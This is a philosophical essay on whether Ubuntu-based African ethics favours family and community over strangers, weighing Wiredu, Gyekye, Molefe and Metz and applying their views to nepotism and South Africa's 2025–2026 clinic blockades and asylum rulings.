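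Gyekye is less clear about whose good he means. He describes the common good as what is good "for human beings as such", but also as the good of all the individuals within a society, which its government and laws exist to secure. The two descriptions are compatible if the first is about what the good consists of and the second is about who should receive it from a particular institution. For example, clean water is good for human beings as such, but it does not follow that a town council that supplies its own residents must also supply outsiders who need it just as much.

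The individual residents may still owe him something, since Gyekye does not confine our duties to our own society. But Gyekye concedes that nobody can fulfil their duties to every human being all the time, and he gives no rule for choosing whom to help when we cannot help everybody. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about whom we have duties to and still help her relatives first.

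The common good is also more useful for some problems than for others. Two villages can both enjoy peace without either having less of it. In a drought, though, two villages that share a well may each need all of its water. Both crocodile heads benefit from whatever either of them eats, but one village gets nothing from the water the other drinks. Wiredu's exchange of places suits this case better because it starts from conflicting interests.

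Wiredu and Gyekye also seem to disagree about whether helping each other with the harvest is a moral obligation. Wiredu treats the arrangement as a custom. Gyekye quotes the proverb "Life is mutual aid", in which the Akan word for mutual aid, *nnoboa*, means helping each other on the farm, and he concludes that mutual aid is a moral obligation. He also thinks principles that develop in one society can apply to all societies, so he would presumably expect more of the American farmers.

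But part of his argument for mutual aid is that if people refuse to help, others may refuse them in turn. This gives a farmer a good reason to help his neighbour but a poor reason to help the fisherman in Chile, who will probably never be in a position to refuse him anything.

### Family, ancestors and personhood

In his two 2016 papers, Molefe argues that impartiality does not fit three central features of African moral thought. One is the high value it places on the family. African philosophers often model the good community on a family, and Augustine Shutte describes the family as good in itself. Molefe also quotes Ramose, who writes that it is unethical to deny ubuntu to a member of the family "in the first place", and then to the community at large.

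Wiredu can accept most of this. People can treasure their families and spend most of their time and money on them without thinking that a brother's minor wish matters more than a stranger's life. Ramose's "in the first place" is harder to reconcile with this view because it suggests an order of priority. But Ramose is not describing a case in which the family and the stranger need the same thing, so it is unclear how much he would let the stranger lose.

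Molefe's second example is the veneration of ancestors. Each family honours its own dead and asks them to keep misfortune away from their descendants, and outsiders may have no part in some of the rites. This is partial, but tending one's own grandfather's grave takes nothing from outsiders, and it looks like the kind of practice that Wiredu would assign to an ethic.

Molefe would answer that ancestors are more than objects of a custom, because people regard them as moral examples and guardians. But they became ancestors by living morally good lives, and if Wiredu is right about strict morality, those lives included treating strangers fairly.

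Molefe relies most on the third feature, personhood. He argues that a truly African moral theory must fit the idea of earned personhood, that this idea implies partiality, and that Wiredu's theory is therefore not truly African. He thinks personhood is partial in two ways. A person must look after those close to her before the wider community, and she has special reason to pursue her own moral development because it is hers.

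The second kind of partiality need not disadvantage outsiders. Nobody else can develop my character for me, but I may have to develop it by helping other people, including strangers. Gyekye's examples support this. He says that calling someone a person can mean that he is generous, peaceful or humble, and none of these virtues is limited to how he treats relatives.

Molefe's own 2021 paper contains the best reply to the first kind. He argues there that Wiredu always treats personhood as part of an ethic. Wiredu thinks the standards for being a person, such as economic success and raising one's children well, need some modification for contemporary society, but he does not think strict morality can change in this way. If personhood is a custom, it can favour relatives without contradicting an impartial morality that sets limits on custom.

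This reply conflicts with the view of many philosophers, including Metz and Ikuenobe, that personhood is a properly moral idea, and Molefe's paper explicitly does not try to settle whether Wiredu is right to disagree. But the charge that sympathetic impartiality is not distinctively African should not trouble Wiredu much, because he never claimed that it was.

### Is the golden rule too vague?

Molefe reports a different objection from Metz, who rejects the golden rule as "indeterminate", meaning that it does not settle which actions are right. This could be true in at least two ways.

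One difficulty is that the result depends on which of their own beliefs and feelings people keep when they imagine being someone else. A devout king who imagines himself as a servant but keeps his own beliefs about the afterlife might sincerely welcome being killed, but he will not if he also takes on the servant's fear. The other difficulty is that an action can affect several people who want different things. The teacher will want the 500 rand both when she imagines being the widow and when she imagines being the stranger, so she still has to compare the two positions.

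Wiredu's defenders could answer the objection by saying that his golden rule is a procedure rather than a formula, and that a procedure can be useful even if people must supply facts and judgement to get an answer from it. Eze and Metz, in *Emergent Issues in African Philosophy*, an interview with Wiredu, describe the rule as "a procedural standard" that invites empathy. *Kantian ethics and African philosophy* (2021) defends Kant in a similar way against Hegel's complaint that Kant's supreme moral principle was empty, suggesting that Hegel may have misunderstood what sort of principle it was meant to be. Wiredu might not welcome the comparison, since the article counts him among Kant's critics.

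A procedure that allows the king to kill his servants is of little use, so Wiredu also needs to say which interests count. He can appeal to well-being, which he does not define but which Molefe suggests understanding as the fulfilment of basic human needs. The king then has to ask what the servant needs, whatever he himself believes about the afterlife, and one obvious need is to stay alive. The teacher can compare a threat to someone's life with a plainer funeral.

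*A Critique of Kwasi Wiredu's Moral Theory* objects that the golden rule appears to be unrelated to welfare. A person could apply the rule to her tastes without thinking about anyone's needs. Wiredu connects the rule to welfare when he says that harmonising interests is the means to well-being, but basing the comparison on needs goes beyond his wording of the rule. Comparing needs also leaves some cases undecided, because two people's needs can be equally urgent. On Molefe's 2017 reading, custom may then decide, which usually helps the person who already belongs.

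### Where charity starts

Wiredu himself seems to give the partialist some support. In a 1992 passage that Molefe quotes in several papers, he describes the Akan ideal of a person as someone who can provide for "self, family, and a potentially wide group of kin dependents" and also contribute substantially to society at large. He adds that this does not require constant self-denial, because the Akans know that "charity further afield must start at home".

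Molefe reads this as a ranking of duties. He points out that Wiredu wrote "must", and that the list moves outward from the self to the family, the wider kin and society. He also thinks people would fault a man who gave to society at large while neglecting his family.

The sentence can also be read as practical advice. Wiredu is explaining why people need not deny themselves everything, and a farmer who gives away all his seed will have nothing to give next year. Wiredu says that charity *further afield* starts at home, which suggests that people acquire the means to help others there, or perhaps the habit. He also regarded the family as the best school of moral education. Even if the sentence does express a ranking, the passage describes personhood, so on Molefe's later reading the ranking would belong to an ethic and would have to yield to strict morality in an emergency.

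The two interpretations differ most when a man's relatives already have enough. Suppose he has fed and housed his family and has 500 rand left. His brother would like a better phone, and a stranger needs medicine. If relatives always come first, the brother gets the phone. If Wiredu was giving practical advice, the man has already followed it and can buy the medicine. The practical reading seems closer to what Wiredu meant, because in the same passage he expects the man to contribute substantially to society, and a man who put every wish of his relatives first would have little left for that.

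## The partial readings that put family and community first

On Molefe's reading of Wiredu, a mother's extra concern for her own child is a custom that strict morality permits. Other writers on African ethics think this partiality is part of morality itself. In their view, a woman who helps her brother no more than she would help a stranger in the same position has wronged him.

The partial readings give different reasons for putting family and community first. A person might owe a relative more because they are related by blood, because they have shared a life, or because looking after the people close to her is part of being a good person. Which reason is right usually makes no difference, since people tend to grow up with their relatives and feel ashamed of neglecting them. It matters when relatives have lost touch, or when someone's closest companion is not a relative.

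### Kinship

In an encyclopedia entry from 1998, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes kinship as a basis for special treatment in traditional African ethical thought. Molefe (2018), in *Personhood and partialism in African philosophy*, quotes his example of someone who gives a woman shelter "because she is my kinswoman". Appiah calls this kind of reason "indexical" because, like the word "my", it refers to whoever is acting. If she is my cousin and not yours, I have a reason to take her in that you don't.

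Appiah also calls such reasons "anti-universalizing", though in one sense the rule can be general, since everyone could accept that people should shelter their own kin. But a refugee whose relatives are all dead or far away has no kin in the village, so in practice the rule gives nobody there a reason to shelter her. She has to rely on some other part of morality, such as the hospitality that Gyekye describes.

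Kinship does not depend on affection or on anything the relative has done, which is an advantage: a newborn baby and a brother in prison both have a claim. But it is hard to see why common ancestry should matter so much by itself. Most people would say that an adoptive father owes his daughter as much as any other father does, because he brought her up. A defender could widen "kin" to include adopted children, and Gyekye reports that African cultures already use "brother" very widely. But if "kin" comes to cover every human being, it no longer picks out anyone to favour.

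Appiah is reporting a tradition, and he says only that it permits someone to treat a relative in a certain way. Molefe draws the stronger conclusion that our duties begin with close relations and then extend to strangers.

### A shared history

Metz thinks people gain special claims on one another through what they have done together. His principle of right action has changed over the years, which affects how he can explain these claims.

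*Relational Ethics and Partiality* (Molefe, 2017) quotes the 2009 wording, which says that an action is right insofar as it is a way of living harmoniously or prizing communal relationships, and is otherwise wrong. Prizing such relationships is different from producing as many of them as possible. Someone who only wanted more friendship in the world might betray one friend to bring about two new friendships between other people, which someone who prizes friendship would not do.

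Metz revised the principle in his 2022 book, *A Relational Moral Theory*. He now holds that our basic duties are to individuals capable of communal relationships, not to the relationships themselves, as Woodard explains in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*. On this view, right actions respect that capacity, which means not stunting it, forming such relationships with people, and helping them form others.

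Nearly every adult has the capacity to commune, so that capacity alone puts nobody first. Partiality enters because people have communed with some individuals and not with others. Metz (2025), in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, a reply to six critical articles, says that when someone has actually communed with others, there is "some extra moral reason" to meet their needs before those of other people. Rhodes University's *How Ubuntu impacts legal ethics* reports that he made the same point in a lecture, saying that everyone is "a potential site of communion" but that we owe somewhat more aid to those with whom we have already communed. In a 2011 article that Molefe quotes, Metz and Daniel Bell write that duties to help are strongest within personal relationships and weaken with distance.

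The extra reason depends on what Metz calls "long and strong ties". Length is easy enough to measure, and one could judge strength by how much identity and solidarity the tie involves. Two clerks who have shared an office for twenty years, but would not visit each other in hospital, have a long but rather weak tie. Metz does not explain how to compare that tie with a strong six-month-old friendship.

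Metz sets a limit on favouring one's own in his reply to Edwin Etieyibo, who wrote one of the six articles. Etieyibo asks why, if people in communal relationships come first, a firm should not sell cigarettes only to distant strangers and bring the profits home. Metz replies that harming people is different from choosing whom to help. He believes people have rights, so it is normally wrong to treat innocent people in a very unfriendly way, even if doing so would produce more friendliness overall. "Unfriendly" treatment includes subordinating people, harming them, and showing indifference to their good. Using people's addiction to sell them something that may kill them is unfriendly wherever they live.

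Metz can therefore say, as he did in the talk that Wright summarised, that people should give priority to maintaining their existing ties and still treat nobody as one of "them". The two brothers who reconciled by plotting to ruin the trader next door broke this rule, however much the plot helped their relationship. The rule protects people because they are innocent, whatever group they belong to. Metz thinks a peacekeeper may shoot men who are trying to kill a woman because of her ethnicity, if that is the only way to save her, and this holds even if the men are his cousins.

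The word "indifference" makes the limit hard to locate. If a man walks past a stranger bleeding by the road to take cake to a friend, he has not harmed the stranger, but he has surely expressed indifference to the stranger's good. The ban would then also restrict how people choose whom to help, though Metz does not say how often.

### Good character

In his 2018 article, Molefe asks what kind of partiality earned personhood implies. He traces a connection between the two ideas and says that he is not defending either.

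Following the British philosopher John Cottingham, Molefe distinguishes agent-centred partialism, which means favouring oneself and one's own plans, from other-centred partialism, which means favouring family, friends and other close relations. He connects personhood to both. On his account, the goal of personhood is to perfect one's own humanity, which supports the agent-centred kind, but one reaches that goal by relating well to others and promoting their well-being, which supports the other-centred kind.

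Molefe supports the agent-centred half with the "projects" view, which he takes from Cottingham and Bernard Williams. A person's plans and commitments make her who she is. A morality that required a violinist to give her music no more weight than anyone else's hobby would require her to give up a large part of herself. Molefe argues that becoming a good person is also a project, perhaps the central one in a human life, so each of us should give our own moral growth priority. Friends, relatives and colleagues usually belong among a person's projects too, so favouring oneself leads to favouring them.

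The other-centred half of Molefe's argument doesn't show that family and community come first, because people can be generous or hospitable to strangers as well as to relatives. To support that priority, Molefe relies on what he sees as agreement among African philosophers that charity begins at home. The priority therefore seems to come from the tradition, and the idea of personhood does little to explain it.

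He supports his view with the example of someone who went off to help the whole world, as Mother Teresa did, and neglected her own family. He says she would strike people as "a moral leper", and they probably would think badly of her. But the example shows only that a good person does not neglect her family, which she can manage without always putting them first.

### Four people who need money

Suppose a carpenter has 3,000 rand to give away, and four people ask her for it. The first is her brother, who grew up with her, but the two have not spoken for fifteen years. The second is a colleague of twenty years who is also a good friend. The third is a neighbour who moved in last week. Each of these three needs 3,000 rand to mend a roof that will leak when the rains come. The fourth is a stranger in another town who will go blind without an operation that costs the same amount.

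| Who asks | Kinship | Shared history | Good character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estranged brother | Comes first | Has a claim from childhood, perhaps a faded one | Has a claim as family, but may no longer be part of her projects |
| Colleague of twenty years | No special claim | Probably the strongest claim of the three with leaking roofs | Has a claim as part of her life and work |
| New neighbour | No special claim | Hardly any special claim yet | No claim as an intimate, though a good person welcomes newcomers |
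| Stranger going blind | No special claim | No special claim, but the greater need counts | No special claim, but the greater need counts |

The clearest disagreement is about the brother and the colleague. Kinship favours the brother even if he and the carpenter can't stand each other. On Metz's view the colleague probably comes first, because their tie is both long and strong. But Metz speaks of people with whom one *has* communed, so the carpenter's childhood with her brother might still count. The brother's claim could come close to the colleague's if ties last for ever, but if they fade, fifteen years of silence may have reduced it to very little. Metz does not settle this in his reply, and the answer would matter to anyone who has emigrated or divorced.

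Molefe's account supports two answers about the brother. African philosophers generally attach great value to family, and people might think less of a woman who let her brother's roof fall in. But the projects view favours people who are part of her life as she now lives it, and he isn't. She could make reconciliation one of her projects, in which case the money might be a good way to begin.

The neighbour fares badly on all three grounds. One person who puts old friends before a newcomer does little damage, but if everyone in the street does the same, the newcomer always comes last. Woodard remarks that perhaps no individual has a duty to befriend a particular person, but people fail collectively if none of them does. The same could be true of mending a newcomer's roof. Metz can say that the carpenter also has a duty to form new relationships, which gives her a reason to start with the man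 next door, but this reason seems weaker than the one her colleague has already given her.

The stranger's case is the hardest because none of the three grounds is about need. They explain why someone has a claim beyond the ordinary one, but the carpenter still has to weigh the colleague's extra claim against the stranger's eyesight.

### How much priority?

To make that comparison, she would need to know how much extra weight a tie carries. Suppose that mending a roof is worth 10 and saving someone's sight is worth 60. If her colleague's interests count double, the roof scores 20 and the stranger gets the money. If they count ten times as much, the roof scores 100, so the colleague gets the money and the stranger goes blind. Both multipliers are compatible with the colleague having "some extra" claim, or with her duties to him being more pressing.

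None of the three accounts gives a number or rule for how much more weight duties to those close to us should carry. Appiah reports only that kinship gives a reason. Molefe says that we have "prior and weightier duties" to those close to us, but not how much weightier. Bell and Metz describe duties that fade with distance, but don't say how quickly.

Metz comes closest to stating a rule in another reply to Etieyibo, who thinks people should meet the most urgent needs whoever has them. Etieyibo imagines a parent who can either give a stranger abroad a farming tool or a textbook, or give his own son a toy or new shoes. The tool is plainly more important because the stranger needs it for subsistence. Metz answers that a lot depends on details such as whether the son already has enough toys, and whether his old shoes are worn through or so scruffy that people notice them at social functions.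 If readers think these details matter, he says, they already believe that something besides degree of need should decide who gets help.

This argument does not work as it stands. Whether a boy's shoes have holes is a fact about how much he needs new ones, so Etieyibo can ask the same questions. A test for partiality would have to keep the shoes the same and change whose son is wearing them. Many people would probably still favour their own son in that case, which is what Metz wants to show.

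Metz concludes that one can have sufficient reason to meet the "moderate" interests of intimates, but not their trivial ones, before the urgent interests of strangers. For the carpenter, this roughly means that the stranger's sight comes before her colleague's wish for a nicer front door, but perhaps not before his leaking roof. This allowance is generous. If scruffy shoes are enough to make a boy's interest moderate, his embarrassment at a party could come before a stranger's means of growing food. Metz says only that people *can* have sufficient reason to choose this way, and he treats the tie as one factor among others. Still, the rule's effect on outsiders depends on what counts as moderate.

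African theories are not the only ones that lack a number. Friends and parents rarely use multipliers, and a theory that supplied one might be less believable. But the range of answers is so wide that two people could both accept Metz's principle, know all the facts about the carpenter, and still give the money to different recipients.

### The person or the relationship

In his 2017 article, Molefe has a more basic complaint about Metz. A father comes to a river where two people are drowning, one of them his daughter. He can save only one, and he saves her. Hardly anyone would object, but Molefe asks what the father's reason should be, a question that philosophers who write about partiality call the "focus problem". In 2007 Metz located basic moral value in relationships between individuals, so on his account the reason is apparently that they are parent and child. Molefe thinks the father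 should be thinking about the girl herself, who is about to die.

Molefe points out that Metz had used a similar argument against the ethic of personhood. According to that ethic, I should help others because it will make me a better person, and Metz objected that I should help them because it is good for them. Molefe turns this objection against Metz, but it applies at least as strongly to Molefe's own 2018 article. There he quotes the objection and agrees that the reasons are about the agent, but denies that this makes them selfish. The girl in the river might not want her father to be thinking about either their relationship or his moral development.

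Molefe also argues that, on Metz's theory, a passing stranger who saved the girl would not have done something properly right, because the two share no "we". This seems unfair. Metz's principle makes actions right *insofar as* they prize communal relationships, which allows for degrees of rightness, and he ranks solidarity above identity when the two conflict. A stranger who dives into a river to save someone else's child shows a great deal of solidarity.

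In *For the Sake of Friendship*, Metz argues that a sharing relationship can itself provide a reason to help. He distinguishes this relationship-based reason from a partialist one and answers objections from Simon Keller, one of the philosophers Molefe relies on. The 2022 version of Metz's theory also avoids much of the focus problem, because if our basic duties are to individuals, the father can save his daughter for her own sake.

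But he could save the other child for that child's sake too. Both children have the capacity for harmony, so respect for the capacity does not explain why he should choose his daughter. Woodard finds it puzzling, though not in connection with partiality, that the capacity should have supreme value in its own right, since we usually value a capacity for what people can achieve with it. If the capacity is valuable because communal relationships are, it is easy to see why an existing relationship should count, but the theory then moves back towards the version that Molefe attacked. If the capacity is valuable in its own right, the theory mostly avoids the focus problem but loses the obvious explanation for favouring one's own.

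Metz might use a comparison with Kantian ethics that Woodard quotes. Kantians respect people's capacity to set goals partly by helping them with the goals they have chosen, such as collecting coins. Similarly, we might respect people's capacity for relationships by supporting the relationships they have formed. That gives the father a reason to protect his bond with his daughter. But it also gives him a reason to protect the other child's bond with her own father, so it does not explain why his own bond comes first.

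Woodard also asks about toxic relationships. People could use their capacity for identity and solidarity to keep up a relationship that makes everyone in it miserable. Woodard asks how Metz can explain why they have no reason to do so without appealing to the badness of the relationship. This matters for the estranged brother, because if he spent their childhood humiliating the carpenter, the length of their tie should hardly count in his favour. Metz could reply that such a relationship was never a strong tie, since solidarity requires acting to make the other person's life better.

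Woodard also doubts that the capacity to act should make someone's interests more important, which raises an awkward case within the family. Suppose the carpenter's mother has such severe dementia that she can no longer identify with anyone, and that she and a stranger without dementia both need a life-saving drug, but there is only one dose. In answering another critic, Darrel Moellendorf, Metz says it would be wrong to sacrifice the urgent interests of a being with full moral status for those of a being with partial status, and he gives people with dementia as an example of partial status. Taken literally, this means the carpenter should give the drug to the stranger, despite a lifetime of shared history with her mother.

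Metz may be able to avoid this problem, as most people who find Ubuntu attractive would hope. "Sacrifice" might not cover a failure to help, and he says in the same passage that moral status alone does not always determine the right action.

### Room for oneself

Molefe's other objection in 2017 is that a theory built wholly on relationships cannot explain the priority people may give themselves. He imagines having saved enough money for a doctorate in philosophy, which is his life's project, when a friend needs the same money for her first degree. Metz's theory apparently requires him to give up the doctorate, because paying for his friend would express both identity and solidarity, while paying for himself seems to express neither. He could argue that the doctorate would bring him into a community of philosophers, but Metz gives existing relationships priority over ones a person might form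 later.

In a second example, a man discovers that he would have a more fulfilling life as a bachelor, perhaps making art he never shows anyone. Metz's theory seems to favour marriage anyway. Molefe treats the claim that people may put themselves first as an intuition any good moral theory should accommodate, and does not argue for it from first principles.

Giving priority to oneself affects outsiders as well as intimates. If I may spend my savings on my doctorate when a friend needs the money, I may presumably do the same when a stranger needs it, unless the stranger's need is much greater. My own claim is therefore another that comes before the outsider's, and I both benefit from that priority and make the decision.

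Metz (2025), in *Duties to Oneself in the Light of African Values*, provides material for an answer, though he does not discuss Molefe's two examples there. He proposes that people should be friendly towards themselves much as they should be towards others. Identifying with oneself includes pursuing one's goals with foresight and taking pride in one's achievements. Solidarity with oneself includes meeting one's own needs out of compassion. Metz lists twenty plausible duties to oneself, such as not becoming a workaholic, not getting into massive debt for inessentials and leaving an abusive relationship, and argues that the harmony theory accounts for them. He also mentions a graduate student who feels guilty for letting herself down by neglecting her thesis.

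So the doctoral student does owe herself something, but Metz doesn't settle whether she owes herself more than she owes her friend, because he explicitly sets aside how weighty duties to oneself are compared with other duties. He says a little more about the bachelor in his reply to Qingjuan Sun, who worried that Metz's theory deprives people of the right to be alone. Metz answers that even if people have a duty to share themselves with others, it does not follow that anyone may force them to. He adds that a duty to oneself might sometimes require withdrawing from society. The bachelor may prefer the second answer, since under the first he could still be doing wrong by living alone.

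Molefe anticipated this kind of answer and thinks it gets the order of explanation backwards. In his view, my relationships matter partly because they are among my projects, while Metz would value my projects only for what they contribute to relationships. Metz's newer account weakens that objection, since being friendly to oneself includes advancing one's own ends for one's own sake. But a person alone in a room may not be relating to anyone, and Metz himself puts "relate" in quotation marks when he introduces the idea.

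Molefe's own theory may not handle the doctorate any better. Personhood gives priority to the project of moral growth, and a career in philosophy is a different project. Metz observes that most African philosophers probably take personhood to consist entirely in how one treats others. If they are right, paying for a friend's first degree might do more for Molefe's character than paying for his own doctorate.

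## Limits on favouring one's own in public jobs and public clinics

The carpenter who had to choose between her brother, a colleague and a stranger was giving away her own money. Suppose she instead runs a town's roads department and has a job to fill. The town pays the wages, and everyone in town uses the roads. A writer who thinks Ubuntu puts family first still has to say whether she may give the job to her cousin. A nurse at a public clinic faces much the same question when her aunt is in the queue, and a government faces it on a larger scale when some of the people in the queue are foreigners.

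### Hiring a cousin

Msibi (2019), in *Ubuntu and Corruption*, a master's report that Molefe supervised, asks whether Ubuntu condemns nepotism. South Africa's former Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, had reported cases of nepotism at the state passenger rail agency.

Hiring the cousin might look like solidarity, because he is out of work and a job would do more for him than any present the official could afford. He is also family, so she would be acting for someone who is already part of a "we". Metz wrote in 2010 that a person's existing communal relationships have "a principled priority". If she should put her cousin first when she gives away 3,000 rand, it seems odd that she should ignore him when she has something far more valuable to give.

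The British philosopher John Cottingham, who defends partiality in private life, replies that public goods exist to serve society at large and do not belong to the official. Msibi suspects this answer depends on a Western picture of the state as neutral and impersonal, so he looks for a reason within Ubuntu.

He finds one in a 2009 chapter by Metz, who argues that a state would produce "division and ill will" if it routinely used its resources to benefit officials' relatives in ways known to harm the public. Since division and ill will are the opposites of harmony, nepotism is wrong for the same reason as other wrong acts. Msibi adds that officials usually hide such appointments, which is unfriendly in itself because people in a harmonious relationship work towards their goals together.

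These arguments leave some gaps. Metz is writing about a routine practice, and a single appointment that nobody discovers may cause no ill will. Msibi's point about secrecy covers that case, but not an official who openly announces that she is hiring her cousin. In a town where everyone expected officials to look after their relatives, people might not resent the hiring much.

Metz's later theory does better here because it holds that people owe duties to individuals and may not treat innocent people with indifference. If an official has already decided the result of an interview and a better-qualified applicant pays for a bus to attend it, then on this theory she has wronged him, whether or not he ever finds out and whether or not his neighbours would have done the same in her place.

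The case of two equally good candidates is harder. When a neighbour and a stranger equally needed the one free seat in a car, most of the views let the driver take her neighbour. By the same reasoning, the official could give the job to a cousin who tied with another candidate, since the public would lose nothing. But the other candidate cannot check that the tie was real, and the official is badly placed to judge it. Msibi does not discuss ties, but he puts so much weight on public trust that he would probably want somebody else to choose.

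Metz does let the state favour two groups. He thinks it owes gratitude to those who risked their lives for the state or the public, such as veterans of the struggle against apartheid, and repentance to those it has treated unjustly. He compares the second case to friendship, where someone who has wronged a friend should make amends before making two new ones. Msibi suggests that the favours might include money, a leadership post or a state funeral, and thinks the argument supports affirmative action by race.

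Veterans and victims of injustice have a tie to the state, while an official's cousin has a tie only to the official. This is probably the best explanation of why nepotism is wrong on a view that allows partiality. When an official hires someone for the roads department, she is acting for the town, and her family ties give the town no reason to favour anyone. If her cousin is a veteran, the state may favour him for that reason, but it should then favour other veterans just as much.

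Msibi says that he has followed only one interpretation of Ubuntu and has not tried to criticise it. He also leaves open whether some kinds of nepotism might be acceptable.

### Home and office

Molefe's work suggests a more general way to draw the line. In his papers on personhood, he connects becoming a good person with giving priority to oneself and the people one is close to. But when Molefe and Muade (2024) discuss politics in *Ubuntu, Umuntu and Ubuntu*, they start from dignity, which every human being (*umuntu*) has, whether or not he acquires the virtue of *ubuntu*. They argue that this dignity requires the state to treat people fairly and as equals.

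Together, these claims place partiality in personal life and impartiality in politics. Molefe and Muade do not state this as a rule, and they think virtues such as kindness matter in public life too. But this division is a natural way to reconcile what Molefe says about families with what he says about governments.

According to Molefe and Muade, dignity creates two duties. People have a strict duty not to harm a being with dignity, even if doing so would benefit society as a whole, and a duty to help create the conditions for a dignified life. Molefe and Muade mention the Kenyan philosopher Odera Oruka, who called these conditions the "human minimum" and included health, subsistence and education. Officials who distribute such goods should not consider family ties.

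Many people have to be both impartial and partial at work. If a nurse's aunt comes to the nurse's clinic with a sprained wrist, she should wait behind a man with chest pains and behind a woman with the same injury who came earlier. The nurse can still ask a colleague to cover for ten minutes while she sits with her aunt, and she can drive her home after work and cook for her. Separating professional and family duties in this way doesn't settle what the nurse should do if her aunt is dying and no colleague is free, but that case would be hard to resolve under most codes of professional conduct too.

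A bigger difficulty for outsiders is that impartiality always applies within some group. Molefe and Muade write that public institutions should protect "the dignity of each citizen", and they describe Oruka's minimum as something the state owes its citizens. Yet a foreigner is *umuntu* too, and they say that dignity binds people in every kind of society. The duty not to harm therefore clearly protects her, but it is less clear that the state owes her treatment at a public clinic. A government could be fair to every citizen, give foreigners nothing, and claim to have followed most of what Molefe and Muade say about institutions.

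### Clinics, courts and marches

South Africans have been fighting over this question at the doors of public clinics. Operation Dudula, whose name means "push back" in Zulu, is a movement that blames foreigners for crime and unemployment. According to Modern Ghana, its members spent months outside clinics in the provinces of Gauteng and KwaZulu-Natal, checking identity cards and refusing entry to anyone who was not South African. In August 2025, Doctors without Borders said that the campaign had disrupted care at dozens of clinics for thousands of people, including children, women late in pregnancy, and people with serious illnesses such as diabetes or HIV. The charity also said it had seen security and hospital staff collaborating with the group at two clinics.

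A second movement, March and March, appeared in 2025 and spread from KwaZulu-Natal. Haffajee (2026), in *Hate on parade*, describes its marches through Tshwane and Johannesburg in late April 2026 and says the movement works closely with Operation Dudula. It demands stricter visas, a review of asylum policy and action against businesses that employ undocumented foreigners. Both groups say they object only to illegal migration, but Haffajee finds that distinction hard to see in what they say and do. The International Commission of Jurists' *South Africa must act urgently against xenophobia and violence* (2026) reports that such groups told undocumented people, and in some cases foreigners in the country legally, to leave by 30 June 2026. It adds that people tried to check identity documents at clinics and workplaces during these campaigns.

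The High Court in Johannesburg had already ruled against Operation Dudula on 4 November 2025. It found that the group and its leaders had engaged in intimidation, harassment and incitement on grounds of nationality, social origin and ethnicity. According to Haffajee's summary, only police and immigration officers may ask people to prove their right to be in the country. The order also forbids the group's leaders to block access to healthcare, interfere with schools, evict foreigners from their homes or remove them from trading stalls.

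Sporadic pickets continued, and the authorities failed to stop them. The same court then ordered officials to take all reasonable measures to give everyone seeking health services safe access, and it named the municipalities, the health department and the police as having that duty. Judge Stuart Wilson described xenophobia as "merely another kind of racism" and called it "a great pity" that anyone had needed to go to court over this.

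The Constitutional Court's judgment of 7 July 2026 was about asylum. The case arose from amendments to the Refugees Act that took effect in 2020 (Daily Maverick, 2026). Under these amendments, people who had entered the country unlawfully had to show an immigration official "good cause" for doing so before they could apply for asylum. Liesel Fourie, an attorney at a refugee rights centre, said that these interviews never took place and that her office never received a decision. Tens of thousands of people were therefore unable to apply. The Scalabrini Centre, a Cape Town organisation that defends immigrants' rights, challenged the amendments in April 2025. The Western Cape High Court struck them down on 15 May 2025, and the Constitutional Court confirmed that ruling.

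The judgment gives people access to the application procedure, but officials may still decide that an applicant is not a refugee. The ruling was not very new, since the same court had held in 2018 that people may apply regardless of how they entered the country or how long they waited. Both rulings rely on the principle of non-refoulement, which forbids states to return people to a place where they face persecution, torture or other serious harm.

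Online posts nevertheless claimed that the court had given immigrants citizenship, jobs and votes. On 28 September, the Department of Home Affairs told its refugee offices to start taking new claims without giving them time to prepare, and hundreds of people queued there. Days of violent protest followed in Durban, in Soweto and outside the Constitutional Court. Daily Maverick says March and March helped fuel the protests by presenting the judgment as a radical change in the law. On 9 October, the department withdrew its instruction, leaving tens of thousands of asylum seekers in the same position as before, but with a court order in their favour. Judges also disagreed about whether people already in detention should be released while they apply, and a larger panel was due to hear that question on 29 October.

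The accounts of these rulings don't mention ubuntu, although the interim constitution of 1993 referred to a need for it. The International Commission of Jurists cites the constitutional rights to dignity, equality and security of the person, along with international human rights law. Daily Maverick explains the refugee judgment through the Refugees Act and earlier cases, and Wilson's reported remarks are about racism, democracy and human rights. The constitution and Molefe's version of Ubuntu both use the word "dignity", but judges can reach the same conclusion as Molefe without using his argument.

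### Could Ubuntu justify the blockades?

South Africa's unemployment rate is around 32 per cent, and a marcher who has queued since dawn at a crowded clinic might reasonably ask why she has to share it with newcomers. She could say that a country is like a family, and that a family feeds its own children first. If people owe more to those they share a long history with, then perhaps South Africans owe more to one another than to people who arrived last year.

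Even if all of this were right, it would not justify blocking people from a clinic. A woman who gives her own money to her brother is choosing whom to help, whereas a man who blocks a clinic is stopping a nurse from helping somebody else. Metz said much the same about the cigarette firm, arguing that favouring some people does not entitle anyone to harm others. A patient who misses her HIV treatment because a stranger turned her away over her papers has been harmed, so even a strongly partial version of Ubuntu should condemn what he did.

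He might answer that Metz's rule protects innocent people, and that someone who crossed the border illegally is not innocent. But the men whom Metz's peacekeeper may shoot are trying to kill a woman, while a person who crossed a border and now needs insulin is not attacking anyone. The blockades also affected children, who did not choose where to live, and kept out foreigners in general, many of whom may have had a right to be there.

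The blockades would also achieve less than their supporters might think. According to official figures, there were about 2.4 million immigrants in 2022, nearly four per cent of the population. If immigrants use clinics about as often as everyone else, turning them all away would free roughly one appointment in twenty-five. The true number may be higher, since official counts can miss people who avoid the authorities, but even if it were double, most of the queue would remain.

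It is harder to say what a government itself may do. Suppose nobody blocks the gate, but the health department puts citizens ahead of foreigners on the waiting list for hip replacements. The department is choosing whom to help, so the ban on harming people does not obviously rule it out.

Bell and Metz, in the 2011 article on Confucianism and Ubuntu that Msibi quotes at length, qualify their claim that duties weaken with distance. They say that Ubuntu requires helping refugees "at some cost to citizens", and helping strangers after a car accident even if it makes one late for dinner. Msibi treats such hospitality as less than a moral obligation. That seems too weak, because Bell and Metz speak of obligations that we owe to strangers simply because they are human. The phrase "some cost" leaves unclear whether a citizen should wait an extra hour or an extra year.

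Bell and Metz concede that Ubuntu's hospitality may have come from stable communities that could make exceptions for short-term visitors, which might seem to weaken the claims of migrants who intend to stay. Migrants who have already stayed for years can have a different claim, based on shared history. A Zimbabwean who has cleaned offices in Johannesburg for fifteen years has neighbours, workmates and perhaps a church, and on Metz's view the life she has shared with them gives her a special claim on them. A citizen who grew up in Australia and landed last month has a much weaker claim. A shared history is therefore a reason to favour some people over others, whether or not they are citizens.

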